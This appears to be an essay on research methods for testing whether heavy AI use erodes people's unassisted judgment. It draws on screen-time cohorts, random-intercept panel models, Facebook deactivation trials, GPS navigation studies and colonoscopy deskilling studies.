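If researchers assign fixed tasks, participants can't withhold the work they most want AI for, though they can still refuse the whole test. METR considered this option, which would have given up some of the realism of its first experiment, where programmers unusually worked on tasks they had chosen from their own projects. A test of judgment would lose less by using fixed tasks, because researchers need tasks of known difficulty at every wave anyway.

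METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoided the refusals by letting everyone use AI. Participants had eight hours to make a program run faster, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours. This design compares two AI models, so it can't show what either group could do without AI. Researchers studying judgment could adapt it. They could randomly assign people an assistant that answers immediately or one that first asks for their own attempt, then test everyone without AI. Few people would object to being assigned either assistant, but some would still avoid the test.

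METR warns that randomizing people instead of tasks would lead more people to refuse to take part and make the estimates less precise. If it had split its original 16 programmers into two groups of eight, the standard error of the difference between the groups would have been half a standard deviation. Researchers studying judgment, however, have little choice but to randomize people, because if months of AI use weaken a programmer's judgment, the loss will affect her tasks both with and without AI. To limit unequal dropout, researchers could ask people to agree to either condition before random assignment. Those who would accept only one would then leave before they could distort the comparison, although the results would no longer apply to them.

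Researchers should also ask people who refuse the test why they refused, offer them a ten-minute version, and keep collecting their usage records if they consent. If the share of heavy users who turn down a short, well-paid test rose from 10% to 30% over several years, that would be a finding about their willingness to think without AI, though their ability would remain unknown.

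## Separating cause from prior differences: the youth screen-time cohorts

Heavy and lighter users may have differed before they ever used AI, and keeping heavy users in a panel does not remove those differences. Researchers who study children and screens have struggled with this problem for more than 20 years, while long studies of AI have barely begun. *A Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) covered 22 recent empirical papers on AI. All were single-time studies, although two also had parts that lasted some weeks. In the screen-time cohorts, some associations looked causal until researchers analyzed the data differently.

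### Television at age 1, attention at age 7

In *Early television exposure and subsequent attentional problems in children*, Christakis and colleagues (2004) used data from the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, a long-running American study, to compare the reported television viewing of about 1,300 children at ages 1 and 3 with ratings of their hyperactivity at age 7. They classed children as having attention problems if their ratings were at least 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, which applied to 10% of the children. Each extra daily hour of television at either age was associated with 9% higher odds of attention problems. For a child with a 10% risk, that would mean a rise to about 10.8%.

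Television came before the attention problems, which is necessary for it to have caused them but doesn't prove that it did. Parents may give a fussy toddler more television to calm him, and he may grow into a restless seven-year-old regardless of how much he watches. A family short of money or time might also rely more on television and have other difficulties that affect a child's attention.

In *The Value of Reanalysis*, Foster and Watkins (2010) reanalyzed the same survey, using data on 1,159 children. The 2004 model had assumed that every extra hour multiplied the odds by the same amount. When they let that effect vary with the amount of viewing, they found a link, if any, only at very high levels. Even that disappeared when they added two more background variables. They also used fixed effects, a method that removes the influence of anything that stays constant within the unit being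 compared (such as a child or a family), even if nobody measured it. Again they found no meaningful relation overall.

In *Challenging the Link Between Early Childhood Television Exposure and Later Attention Problems*, McBee, Brand and Dixon (2021) then ran 848 versions of the analysis on data from this survey. Only 166 (19.6%) showed a statistically significant link, and most of those relied on choices that McBee and colleagues considered questionable. The percentage alone doesn't tell us much, because the versions all drew on the same survey and so aren't independent, and a version that omits an important confounder deserves less weight than one that includes it. The better reason to doubt the original finding is that the link disappeared when the models improved.

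Heavy viewing may still be harmful. *The effects of tv/video viewing hours on later ADHD symptoms* (Murray, Casey and colleagues, 2025) followed children in a large British cohort from age 3 to age 5. Children who watched more than three hours a day scored 0.60 points higher on a 10-point scale of ADHD symptoms than children who watched between one and three hours. After the researchers weighted the groups to make them more alike in early temperament, poverty, parents' mental health and other characteristics, and adjusted for the remaining differences, the gap shrank to 0.35 points. Some of the remaining gap may reflect the parents' education, which the weighting failed to balance.

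Murray and colleagues also checked for unmeasured confounders by repeating the analysis with a negative control, an outcome that the exposure should hardly affect. They chose how kind and helpful the children were. Children who watched no television had shown more ADHD symptoms than moderate viewers, but they also differed in kindness and helpfulness, which suggests that something else set those families apart. A panel of AI users could include simple reaction time for the same purpose. If heavy users' reaction times slowed as much as their reasoning declined, researchers should suspect poor sleep or illness before AI use.

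### Hundreds of defensible analyses

Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski applied a similar approach to teenagers' well-being in 2019. They used specification-curve analysis, in which researchers list every defensible way to analyse their data, run them all and plot the results in order of size. A study of AI with three measures of use, four measures of judgment and five optional control variables could be analysed in 3 × 4 × 2⁵ = 384 ways. A researcher who reported only one could pick the one that best suited her expectations, even without meaning to.

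*Improving Transparency*, Orben's thesis chapter based on this work, describes the three datasets: two American school surveys, Monitoring the Future and the Youth Risk and Behaviour Survey, and the Millennium Cohort Study, the British cohort that Murray and colleagues later used. Together they covered 355,358 adolescents between 2007 and 2016. Technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, equivalent to a correlation of about −.06. The median standardized associations in the three datasets ranged from −.01 to −.04. The association between regularly eating potatoes and well-being was nearly as negative, a comparison that was popular with newspapers.

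The psychologists Jean Twenge and Jonathan Haidt became the best-known critics of this conclusion. In their strongest reply, written with two colleagues in 2022, they reran the specification curves on the same three datasets. After reproducing the original results, they changed which analyses counted as defensible. They analysed social media separately from television and other screens, and girls separately from boys. They also kept a well-being scale with many subscales from outweighing the others, and dropped control variables that might be consequences of technology use. Among girls, the median association between social media use and mental health was between −.11 and −.24, stronger than the association of mental health with binge drinking or hard drug use.

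Dropping the last group of controls was important because they may be mediators, the intermediate steps by which a cause produces its effect. If social media makes a girl quarrel with her parents and the quarrels make her unhappy, controlling for closeness to parents hides part of the harm. But closeness to parents could also be a confounder, since a girl who already gets on badly with them may spend more time online. Researchers can't tell which it is from a survey that measures everything at a single point in time.

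The two sides also disagreed about how to express the size of the association. *Screens, Teens, and Psychological Well-Being* (Twenge, Blake and colleagues, 2020), a commentary on another paper by Orben and Przybylski, reports that heavy users of social media were twice as likely to be depressed as light users. A doubled risk can still explain very little of the variation in depression. Suppose 10% of girls are heavy users, and 20% of heavy users are depressed, compared with 10% of other girls. The correlation is then only about .10, and heavy use explains less than 1% of the variation. A study of AI should report both the relative risk and the correlation, since a harm confined to a few heavy users would barely affect a correlation calculated across the whole sample.

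*Specification Analysis for Technology Use and Teenager Well-Being* (Semken and Rossell, 2022) raises a more basic objection to summarizing a specification curve by its median. The median gives every version equal weight, including those that omit a confounder the data clearly support. Suppose AI has no effect on judgment, but a confounder produces an association of −.20 in every version that omits it. If half the versions include the confounder, the median is −.10. In Semken and Rossell's simple simulation, a test based on the median found a nonexistent effect every time.

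Opposite effects can also cancel out. Semken and Rossell weighted each combination of controls by how well the data supported it, and kept devices and outcomes separate. Some of the associations they found were large enough to matter in practice, and teenagers' own reports gave very different results from their parents'. They stress that these associations don't establish causation, because sadness might lead teenagers to use more technology. Specification curves help expose selective reporting, but even 384 analyses can't correct for a confounder that none of them includes.

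### The ABCD Study

Cohorts that follow the same children over time can at least show what came first. The largest American one is the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study. According to *Prospective Predictors of Adolescent Screen Time and Problematic Screen Use*, the study recruited 11,875 children aged 9 to 10 at 21 sites between 2016 and 2018 and is still following them.

Its screen questions have changed as the children have grown older and their devices have changed. According to *Differential Relationships of Child Anxiety and Depression*, the first questionnaire had 14 items, and the highest answer for each type of media was "4+ h" a day. A child who went from four hours of video games a day to nine would have given the same answer both times. From the fourth year, participants reported screen time on their own smartphones separately from their overall screen time, according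 to *Passively sensing smartphone use in teens with rates of use by sex*.

In the second year, the study added questionnaires on problematic use, meaning use that young people find hard to control. *Screen time, problematic screen use, and eating disorder symptoms among early adolescents* notes that only children with a social media account (5,587) received the social media questions, and only those with a phone (7,280) received the phone questions. As more children get accounts, more will answer, so the average could change even if no child's behaviour does. A questionnaire on AI dependence that skips non-users would have the same problem.

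In *Youth screen use in the ABCD study* (2022), Kara Bagot and colleagues tested the social media and video game questionnaires for invariance across sexes and ethnic groups, but not across waves. The social media items had similar loadings across groups, but their intercepts differed, so comparing the averages of girls and boys is risky. The video game questionnaire passed the scalar test across ethnic groups but not across sexes.

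Problematic use has nevertheless predicted later difficulties better than hours have. For a 2025 article in *JAMA*, Yunyu Xiao and colleagues followed 4,285 of the children. Those whose addictive use of social media increased over the years had about twice the risk of suicidal behaviour compared with those whose addictive use stayed low. Total screen time at the start did not predict suicidal behaviour. ReachMD's *Problematic Screen Use in Early Adolescence and Mental Health Outcomes* (2026) summarizes an analysis of more than 8,000 participants aged 11 to 12. Problematic use of phones and social media was associated with more symptoms of depression, attention problems, disturbed sleep and suicidal behaviour a year later.

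However, these results are weak evidence that problematic use is the cause. One item asks whether children become stressed or upset when they aren't allowed to use social media. A child who is already anxious is more likely to agree, and more likely to be anxious a year later. Answers to questions about feeling unable to think without AI could be linked to low confidence for the same reason.

### How stable differences create a false effect

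Researchers often try to settle which way an effect runs with a cross-lagged panel model. Direction is also the issue in the debate between Haidt and the psychologist Candice Odgers. After Babel's *Does Social Media Use at One Time Predict Teen Depression* reviews six longitudinal studies to see whether earlier social media use predicts later depression or the reverse. For AI, let U(t) be a person's AI use at wave t and J(t) her judgment score, both measured from the average. The model is

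J(t) = a·J(t−1) + b·U(t−1) + error

U(t) = c·U(t−1) + d·J(t−1) + error

The coefficient b shows whether, among people with the same judgment score at one wave, those who used more AI scored higher or lower at the next. The coefficient d does the same for the effect of judgment on later AI use. Because the model adjusts for earlier scores, it seems to remove the differences people started with.

Adjusting for an earlier score removes prior differences only partly, because one score is an imperfect measure of a person's usual level. Suppose Lena and Mirko both score 70 in the first year. Lena normally scores about 75 and was having a bad day, while Mirko normally scores about 65 and was having a good one. Lena uses AI for two hours a week and Mirko for ten, and AI has no effect on either of them. A year later they are back at 75 and 65. Because their first scores were the same, the adjustment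 does nothing to reduce the ten-point gap, which then looks like an effect of Mirko's heavier AI use.

In a large group, this happens whenever lighter users tend to have higher stable levels of judgment. Suppose stable differences between people make up 60% of the variation in both AI use and judgment, and these stable levels correlate −.50. The rest is temporary and random. Judgment then correlates .60 with itself from one wave to the next, while AI use and judgment correlate .60 × −.50 = −.30, whether researchers measure them at the same wave or a year apart. With two predictors in standard units, the cross-lagged coefficient is

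b = (correlation of U(1) with J(2) − correlation of U(1) with J(1) × correlation of J(1) with J(2)) / (1 − correlation of U(1) with J(1), squared)

which gives (−.30 + .30 × .60) / (1 − .09) = −.12 / .91, or about −.13. In a panel of 400 people, this would be more than three standard errors from zero. The reverse coefficient d is also −.13, so the data would seem to show a vicious circle in which AI weakens judgment and weak judgment increases AI use, when neither affects the other.

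The random-intercept cross-lagged panel model, which Ellen Hamaker and colleagues proposed in 2015, separates each person's stable level from her deviations around it:

J(t) = wave average + stable personal level + j(t)

U(t) = wave average + stable personal level + u(t)

j(t) = a·j(t−1) + b·u(t−1) + error

u(t) = c·u(t−1) + d·j(t−1) + error

The coefficient b shows whether a person scored above or below her usual level after using more AI than usual for her. In the example, b would be zero. The model needs at least three waves because it identifies the stable level from the part of the correlation between waves that doesn't fade as the waves get further apart.

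Researchers who applied this model to screen time have found small effects. Marginal Revolution's *Are social media really bad for your children?* (2019) quotes a study by Orben, Tobias Dienlin and Przybylski that used it on eight waves of a British household panel. They concluded that the effects of social media on life satisfaction were small at best and ran in both directions. *Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms During Early Adolescence* (2025), by Jason Nagata and colleagues, applied the model to ABCD data. Children who used social media more than they usually did had slightly more depressive symptoms a year later, with standardized coefficients of .07 and .09 in two of the intervals. A rise in symptoms did not predict more use.

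### A panel of 372 medical students

One of the few long studies of AI and critical thinking used the simpler model. *AI literacy mediates AI assisted diagnosis participation and critical thinking* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) followed medical students at three Chinese universities through a year of supervised hospital rotations. The students used software that detects abnormalities on scans and suggests diagnoses. Of the 450 students who started, 372 completed all three waves, which were six months apart. Yang and colleagues report that students who took part more in AI-assisted diagnosis later scored higher on critical thinking, partly because their AI literacy grew.

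This result favours AI, and it deserves the same scrutiny as a report of harm. The article's correlations can be used to check it. The table compares the reported coefficients with those the formula above gives for the same pairs of variables.

| Path | Reported | From the published correlations |
|---|---|---|
| AI participation at start → critical thinking at 6 months | .23 | .11 |
| Critical thinking at start → AI participation at 6 months | .09 | .13 |
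| AI participation at 6 months → critical thinking at 12 months | .22 | .08 |
| Critical thinking at 6 months → AI participation at 12 months | .08 | .15 |

Coefficients calculated from the published correlations are positive in both directions between AI participation and critical thinking. Stable differences would produce this pattern if conscientious students both used the software more and rated their thinking higher. The paths from critical thinking to AI participation are slightly larger, whereas Yang and colleagues report that the paths from AI participation are much larger. Their model also included AI literacy, but adding it to the calculation widens the discrepancy, because the two paths from AI participation to critical thinking fall to about .06 and −.02. The model also adjusted for age, gender and grades, which seem unlikely to explain so large a difference.

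The figures for the role of AI literacy are also inconsistent. The article reports an indirect effect of .142 as 38% of a total effect of .237, but .142 is 60% of .237.

The correlations also show signs of the stable differences that the simpler model leaves out. If each wave depended only on the one before, critical thinking at the start and at 12 months would correlate at about .51, given the other correlations, but the actual correlation is .61. For AI participation, the model implies about .46, and the actual correlation is .58. Random error in the questionnaires could explain part of these gaps. A random-intercept model would be the natural next step, and three waves are enough to fit one.

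A better statistical model couldn't fix the problem with the measures. Students rated their own critical thinking on items such as whether they systematically evaluate evidence before reaching a diagnosis. For the measure of AI participation, they rated how far they critically evaluate the AI's recommendations. Someone who sees herself as a careful thinker would score high on both, so the correlation partly reflects overlap between the measures. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that self-reports may inflate the associations, and that the results may not apply without supervision. Average critical thinking rose from 4.23 to 4.78 on a seven-point scale, but a year of clinical training alone could easily have produced that increase.

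### Which model answers which question

Some methodologists defend the simpler model. Ulrich Orth and colleagues argued in 2021 that it serves a different purpose, which is to test whether people who score higher than others on one measure later change their relative position on another. An employer who wants to know whether heavy AI users will fall behind their colleagues is interested in differences between people, which the random-intercept model is designed to set aside. Richard Lucas replied in 2023, in *Why the Cross-Lagged Panel Model Is Almost Never the Right Choice*, that the simpler model is poorly suited to that question too, because it mixes stable differences with change and so regularly shows effects that do not exist.

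Lucas seems right about the simpler model, but the random-intercept model does have the weakness described in the defence. Suppose a man started relying on AI two years before a panel began, lost ten points of reasoning ability in those two years, and has used AI just as much and scored just as low ever since. The random-intercept model would treat his whole loss as part of his stable level and find no effect. It is good at detecting whether a few months of unusually heavy use precede an unusually low score, but it can entirely miss slow decline under steady heavy use, which is the main worry about AI. The simpler model would pick up some of the man's loss, but could not separate it from any difference that existed before he used AI. Separating the two would require scores from before heavy use began, or an outside event that changed how much people used AI.

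Neither model accounts for confounders that change over time. *Social media and youth mental health* (2024) uses simulations to show how ignoring developmental and social influences can bias a model's conclusions. Suppose a woman becomes a manager between two waves. She starts using AI to write reports, sleeps less and scores four points lower on a reasoning test. Her stable level can't explain the drop, because her situation changed. Researchers using the random-intercept model would attribute the drop to AI unless they had also recorded her promotion.

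Workload can be both a confounder and a mediator. A heavy workload leads people to use AI, and employers may then give more work to people who produce reports faster. Ordinary adjustment for later workload would therefore remove part of AI's effect along with the confounding. Researchers can instead weight people at every wave by how likely their AI use was, given their previous workload, AI use and scores. This extends the weighting that Murray and colleagues used for television, but it still adjusts only for measured confounders.

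### Facebook's arrival and paid deactivation

Researchers can avoid many of these problems when something other than people's own inclinations changes their use. Facebook, for example, opened to American colleges one group at a time, starting in 2004. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin combined these dates with a national survey of college students' health. They compared the change in students' mental health at colleges that had just gained access with the change over the same period at colleges with different access dates. If an index of poor mental health rose by 0.10 at colleges that had just gained access and by 0.02 at colleges still waiting, the estimated effect of access would be 0.08.

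Facebook's arrival at a college worsened students' mental health by an estimated 0.085 standard deviations, with the clearest increase in symptoms of depression. More students also reported that poor mental health had affected their academic work. Students didn't choose when Facebook reached their college, so the result can't come simply from unhappy students deciding to join. The earliest colleges to get Facebook were more selective, but the method removes fixed differences between colleges. The estimate would still be biased if mental health had already been worsening faster at the colleges about to receive Facebook.

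The survey questioned different students in each round, so it can't show how any individual changed. It also measures how Facebook's presence affected a whole campus, including students who never joined, which may be what a college wants to know but isn't the effect of one student's use. Facebook in 2004 was also much simpler than today's social media.

For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri, Sarah Eichmeyer and Matthew Gentzkow instead paid people to deactivate Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. They asked 2,743 American users how much money they would want for doing this, then randomly chose whom to pay among the 61% who would accept less than $102. Deactivation freed about an hour a day and improved a combined measure of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations. It also reduced political polarization and made people less informed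 about the news. Several weeks later, people who had deactivated were still using Facebook less than the control group.

Random assignment removes prior differences of every kind, including those that change over time. But the result applies only to people willing to leave Facebook for $102, and the most attached users are the most likely to have asked for more. Participants also knew what they had given up, which could affect how they rated their own happiness. Four weeks away can't reverse every effect of years of use, so the experiment would not detect any permanent change that early use had made to someone's habits or friendships.

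The two designs give estimates of similar size, which is encouraging, though they measured different outcomes in different periods. A larger pair of experiments by Allcott and colleagues before the 2020 election found smaller improvements in emotional state, of 0.060 standard deviations from deactivating Facebook and 0.041 from deactivating Instagram. None of these studies found an average effect close to the difference one might expect from comparing the heaviest users with the lightest.

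### What carries over to AI

Most of the statistical lessons apply to AI without much change. Researchers running a panel should measure confounders before exposure, include a negative control, and publish the results of all their defensible analyses, not just the median. They should also record people's usual levels over several waves before treating a difference as an effect. The effect sizes don't carry over. Screens as a whole explain 0.4% of the variation in teenagers' well-being, but that figure isn't evidence about whether AI affects reasoning. The older studies that Žnidarič and colleagues reviewed most often examined attention, whereas the AI studies concentrate on critical thinking, creativity and performance on specific tasks.

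Television might affect attention by displacing sleep or play, or by accustoming children to a fast pace, whereas a chatbot can do the thinking that researchers want to measure. This makes one kind of prior difference especially troublesome, because people often turn to AI when a task is too hard for them. A student who starts to struggle in mathematics may use a chatbot more in March and fail a test in June, which would make it look as if AI caused the failure. The random-intercept model would lead to the same mistake, because both changes are departures from the student's usual level. Researchers should therefore ask why people's AI use increased and test them often enough to see whether their scores began to fall first.

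A staggered rollout is also harder to find. ChatGPT became available to most of the world at once, and when an employer or university buys licences, many people already have their own accounts. The arrival of a licence may then change use only slightly. In the Chinese study of homework and exam scores, students chose for themselves when to start, which is weaker evidence than Facebook's schedule provided. Paying people to stop is more practical, and the trial in which ChatGPT users gave up AI for up to two weeks shows that some will agree. It measured loneliness, however, and researchers would need to add unassisted tests. (Randomly encouraging some people to change their use is a gentler version of the same idea.)

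Experiments on individuals may suit AI better than Facebook in one respect. A person who leaves Facebook still has friends who organize their lives on it, so the experiment can't show what would happen if everyone left. A chatbot's help depends much less on who else uses it, although employers may expect more work from everyone when some colleagues use one.

Because people delegate particular tasks to AI, researchers can compare delegated and undelegated skills within the same person, which studies of total screen time can't easily do. Suppose heavy users delegate their writing but still do their own statistics. Over two years, their unassisted writing score falls by six points and their statistics score by two, while both scores fall by one point among lighter users. The extra loss in the delegated skill is (6 − 2) − (1 − 1) = 4 points. Stress, poor sleep or boredom with the study should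 lower both scores, so they are unlikely to explain this difference. A change in people's jobs could still explain it if they had less writing to do and also began delegating the rest. The comparison would also understate the harm if delegating writing weakened reasoning in general, because statistics scores would fall too.

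## Skill before and after a tool arrives: GPS drivers and endoscopists

The screen-time cohorts relied mostly on questionnaires, but comparing delegated with undelegated skills requires testing particular skills. Two studies of narrower tools measured performance. One tested in virtual mazes whether drivers who had used GPS more were worse at finding their way without it. The other counted how often doctors found growths in the bowel without AI, before and after AI became part of their routine. Both reported worse performance with more exposure to the tool, but both results could have other explanations.

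### GPS and two virtual mazes

*Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (Dahmani and Bohbot, 2020) tested 50 people aged 19 to 35 who drove at least four days a week in Montreal. An experimenter asked how many hours a week they used GPS, how long they had done so and whether the amount had changed, then estimated their lifetime hours. These estimates probably contain large errors because people had to remember years of use.

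The first maze had 12 paths leading out from a centre, with landmarks such as pyramids and mountains in the distance. Participants saw the paths in neighbouring pairs and learned which path in each pair led to an object. They could do this by remembering where the object was (a bit to the right of the pyramids) or by memorizing a response (go left on seeing the pyramids). The researchers then paired the paths differently, so a path that had been on the left might now be on the right. The memorized response then led the wrong way, but participants who remembered the location could still find the object.

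In the second maze, participants collected objects from four open paths and then had to find four more in the paths they had not yet visited. Afterwards they described their strategy and drew a map.

Three years later, 13 of the 50 repeated the tests. The table shows how GPS use correlated with the main results. The last column adjusts for people's first scores and their earlier GPS use.

| | Lifetime GPS hours and first score (50 people) | GPS hours since then and change in score (13 people) |
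|---|---|---|
| First trial with new pairs | −.22 | .05 (not reliable) |
| Second trial with new pairs | −.08 (not reliable) | −.68 |
| Map drawing | −.22 | −.52 |
| Landmarks used | −.21 | −.32 |
| Landmarks noticed | −.26 | −.57 (not reliable) |
| Use of a landmark strategy | −.20 | −.27 (not reliable) |

The five reliable associations in the first column are weak, each accounting for 4% to 7% of the variation in scores. They count as reliable partly because Dahmani and Bohbot used one-sided tests, which detect effects only in the expected direction. With 50 people, a correlation must reach about .28 to count as reliable on the usual two-sided test.

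The second column is more striking but much less certain. Even if GPS had no effect, correlations from 13 people would typically be about .3 above or below zero. For map drawing, Dahmani and Bohbot calculated an interval of −.79 to −.21 by repeatedly resampling the same 13 people, but the standard formula gives roughly −.85 to +.12. Only the interval for the −.68 correlation clearly excludes zero by both methods, and that correlation comes from a trial on which lifetime GPS use had made almost no difference at the first visit. In the study's favour, all seven reliable correlations in the follow-up (out of 22) were in the direction of harm, but they came from the same few people on overlapping measures, so they are not seven independent pieces of evidence.

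A correlation between GPS use and change in performance also doesn't show that anyone got worse. Heavy GPS users might have stayed the same while light users did better on their second attempt.

### Did poor navigators choose GPS?

Dahmani and Bohbot argue that GPS caused the decline. They point out that people who used GPS more did not rate their own sense of direction as worse (the correlation with lifetime GPS hours was only .07). If poor navigators had turned to GPS to compensate, heavier users would presumably have rated themselves lower.

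This argument assumes that people know how well they navigate, and the study's results suggest that they didn't. Self-ratings had no reliable relation to performance in the second maze. In the first maze, people who rated themselves highly learned the paths faster but did worse when the pairs changed. Someone can therefore navigate poorly, use GPS constantly and still believe they have a good sense of direction. People may also choose GPS because they find watching the road for landmarks dull, which would lower their scores without making them feel lost.

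The follow-up data can't support the argument because they fit almost any relationship. The correlation between GPS use and change in self-rated sense of direction was .29, with an interval from −.92 to .98. A better check would be whether people who did badly in the mazes at the first visit later used GPS more. With a few hundred people tested three or more times, researchers could separate the effect of poor navigation on later GPS use from the effect of GPS use on later scores. Topete, He and colleagues wrote in *How is GPS used?* that, as of 2024, there was still little research on how GPS use relates to people's ability to navigate without it.

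### Fewer adenomas without AI

The colonoscopy study measured real work, and its result was larger and had stronger statistical support. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Hospitals use this rate to judge quality because patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

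In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI software that marks suspected growths on the screen, and a randomized trial had it switch on automatically on some dates and off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done on AI-free days in the three months after, leaving out each centre's first 100 procedures with the system.

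The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points with a 95% interval of 1.6 to 10.5. On days with AI it was 25.3%, also below the original rate.

The detection rate depends on the patients as well as the person being tested, unlike a maze score. Suppose 40% of patients have an adenoma and a doctor finds at least one in 70% of those patients. The detection rate is 28%. It falls to 22.4% if the doctor's success drops to 56%. It also falls to 22.4% if the doctor's success stays at 70% but only 32% of the new patients have an adenoma.

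### Lost skill, different patients or busier doctors

The recorded differences between patients explain very little of the drop. After AI arrived, patients were slightly younger, which should lower the rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result. The adjustment could not fully account for the reason for the colonoscopy, which was unknown for 37% of patients.

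A bigger change came when Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022. The centres used the freed capacity for people on their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The workload must have grown even more, because the second figure excludes the first 100 procedures at each centre. People from the waiting lists may have had fewer adenomas, and busier doctors may have hurried. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggested the workload as an alternative explanation and questioned whether doctors with 27 years' experience could lose skill in three months.

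Both explanations would also account for the low rate on days with AI, since the patients and the workload had changed on those days too. Deskilling could also account for it if AI made up for only part of the skill the doctors had lost. Zhou (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the study had no data on withdrawal time, the time doctors spend inspecting the bowel as they pull the instrument out. Such data would help show whether the doctors were rushing. Zhou also notes that it is unclear whether all the later patients without AI were randomly assigned. Even perfect randomization would only have made them comparable to patients examined with AI in the same months, not to patients from the previous autumn.

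Among patients with at least one detected adenoma, the average number found stayed at 1.9. Less attentive doctors should also miss some growths in these patients, so the unchanged average slightly favours a change in the patients as the explanation. The estimate is too imprecise to be conclusive.

If the doctors did change, they may have lost attention or motivation rather than ability. In a letter with the same title as the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest a more benign possibility, that doctors who rely on AI to spot growths put more effort into exposing the whole bowel lining and deciding which growths matter. In a reply in the same issue, Budzyń and two colleagues say they designed their study to generate hypotheses, not to give definitive answers.

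### Regression to the mean

The fall was very uneven across the four centres. The later rates in the table follow from the study's published totals.

| | Before AI | After, without AI | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| Centre 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| Centre 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |
| Centre 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |

The centres with the highest starting rates fell most. This doesn't establish that the best doctors lose the most skill, because regression to the mean, which also complicated the studies of medical students, would also produce this pattern. Suppose a centre's long-run rate is 30% and it performs 200 colonoscopies a quarter. Chance alone will put its rate between about 24% and 36% in most quarters. If researchers happen to start in a quarter when the rate is 36%, they should expect a six-point fall even if nothing changes.

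Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that regression to the mean could explain the drop at the centres with high rates. It is a poor explanation for the overall drop, because rates fell at all four centres and the confidence interval already allows for chance variation. Regression to the mean would matter more if the centres had joined the study because of an unusually good autumn, and there is no sign that they did.

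A much larger American study shows how misleading a simple before-and-after comparison can be. In *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, Dominitz, Gawron and McKee (2026) compared 42 randomly selected veterans' health facilities that received AI with 97 that did not. Among doctors whose adenoma detection rate began below 40%, 55% reached that benchmark once AI was available, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. But so did 20% of the low-scoring doctors at facilities without AI. Some of them may have improved, but others had probably just had a bad year. Without the comparison group, the whole 55% would have looked like an effect of AI.

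### What comparison centres would add

A before-and-after study attributes every change to the tool. A difference-in-differences design, used in the study of Facebook's arrival at colleges, subtracts the change in a group that did not get the tool. In this invented example, one group of centres introduces AI after the third quarter, and all rates come from colonoscopies done without AI.

| | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 |
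|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centres that introduce AI | 30% | 29% | 28% | 22% |
| Centres that never use AI | 27% | 27% | 27% | 24% |

The simple before-and-after estimate is 22 − 28 = −6 points. The figure for the other centres also fell by three points, perhaps because patients across the country were different that winter. The difference-in-differences estimate is therefore (22 − 28) − (24 − 27) = −3 points.

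This assumes that without AI, both groups would have changed by the same amount. That is doubtful, because the first group was already losing a point each quarter while the second was steady. If that trend had continued, the first group would have lost another point without AI, which reduces the estimated effect to −2. A study with only one baseline quarter could not have shown the trend. Having several baselines also makes it easier to see whether the last one was unusually high.

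Incomplete examinations could serve as a negative control, because software that marks growths doesn't help a doctor steer the instrument to the far end of the bowel. If incomplete examinations became more common as detection fell, haste or harder cases would be a more likely explanation than AI. In Poland, they rose from four in 795 to eight in 648, which is consistent with haste, but the numbers are too small to mean much.

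Subtracting a second group also adds its random error. With 700 colonoscopies in each of the four groups in the calculation, the standard error of the estimate would be about 3.3 points, so an effect of −3 points would be too small to detect reliably. Having an 80% chance of detecting it would require roughly 6,500 colonoscopies per group, and more if doctors differ widely in how they respond.

The veterans' study had numbers on that scale. Detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at facilities with AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others, so the effect was 4.2 + 0.7 = 4.9 points. This is the effect while AI is available, and Dominitz and colleagues say that deskilling remains undetermined. The study could have measured deskilling directly by turning the software off at random times and comparing those doctors with doctors who never had it. The network has decided to buy the devices for all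 its facilities, so that comparison will soon be impossible there.

### Later studies of endoscopists

The closest attempt to repeat the Polish result found no loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted the colonoscopies in which the doctors found at least one growth of 5 mm or more.

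| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate changed reliably between the first and last periods. For experienced doctors, the interval includes a fall to about 23%, so the study does not rule out a moderate loss. The less experienced doctors' last period came 17 months after their first on average, and what they learned in that time could have hidden a loss.

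Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary, because they tested doctors after AI had gone, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. There are at least two other possible explanations for the different results. AI did not raise the experienced Norwegian doctors' detection rate, so they may have ignored it, which would make it unlikely to weaken their skills. The Norwegian measure also left out the smallest growths, so it may not have captured a decline like the one in Poland. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy there hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), so any growths that doctors missed were probably less serious.

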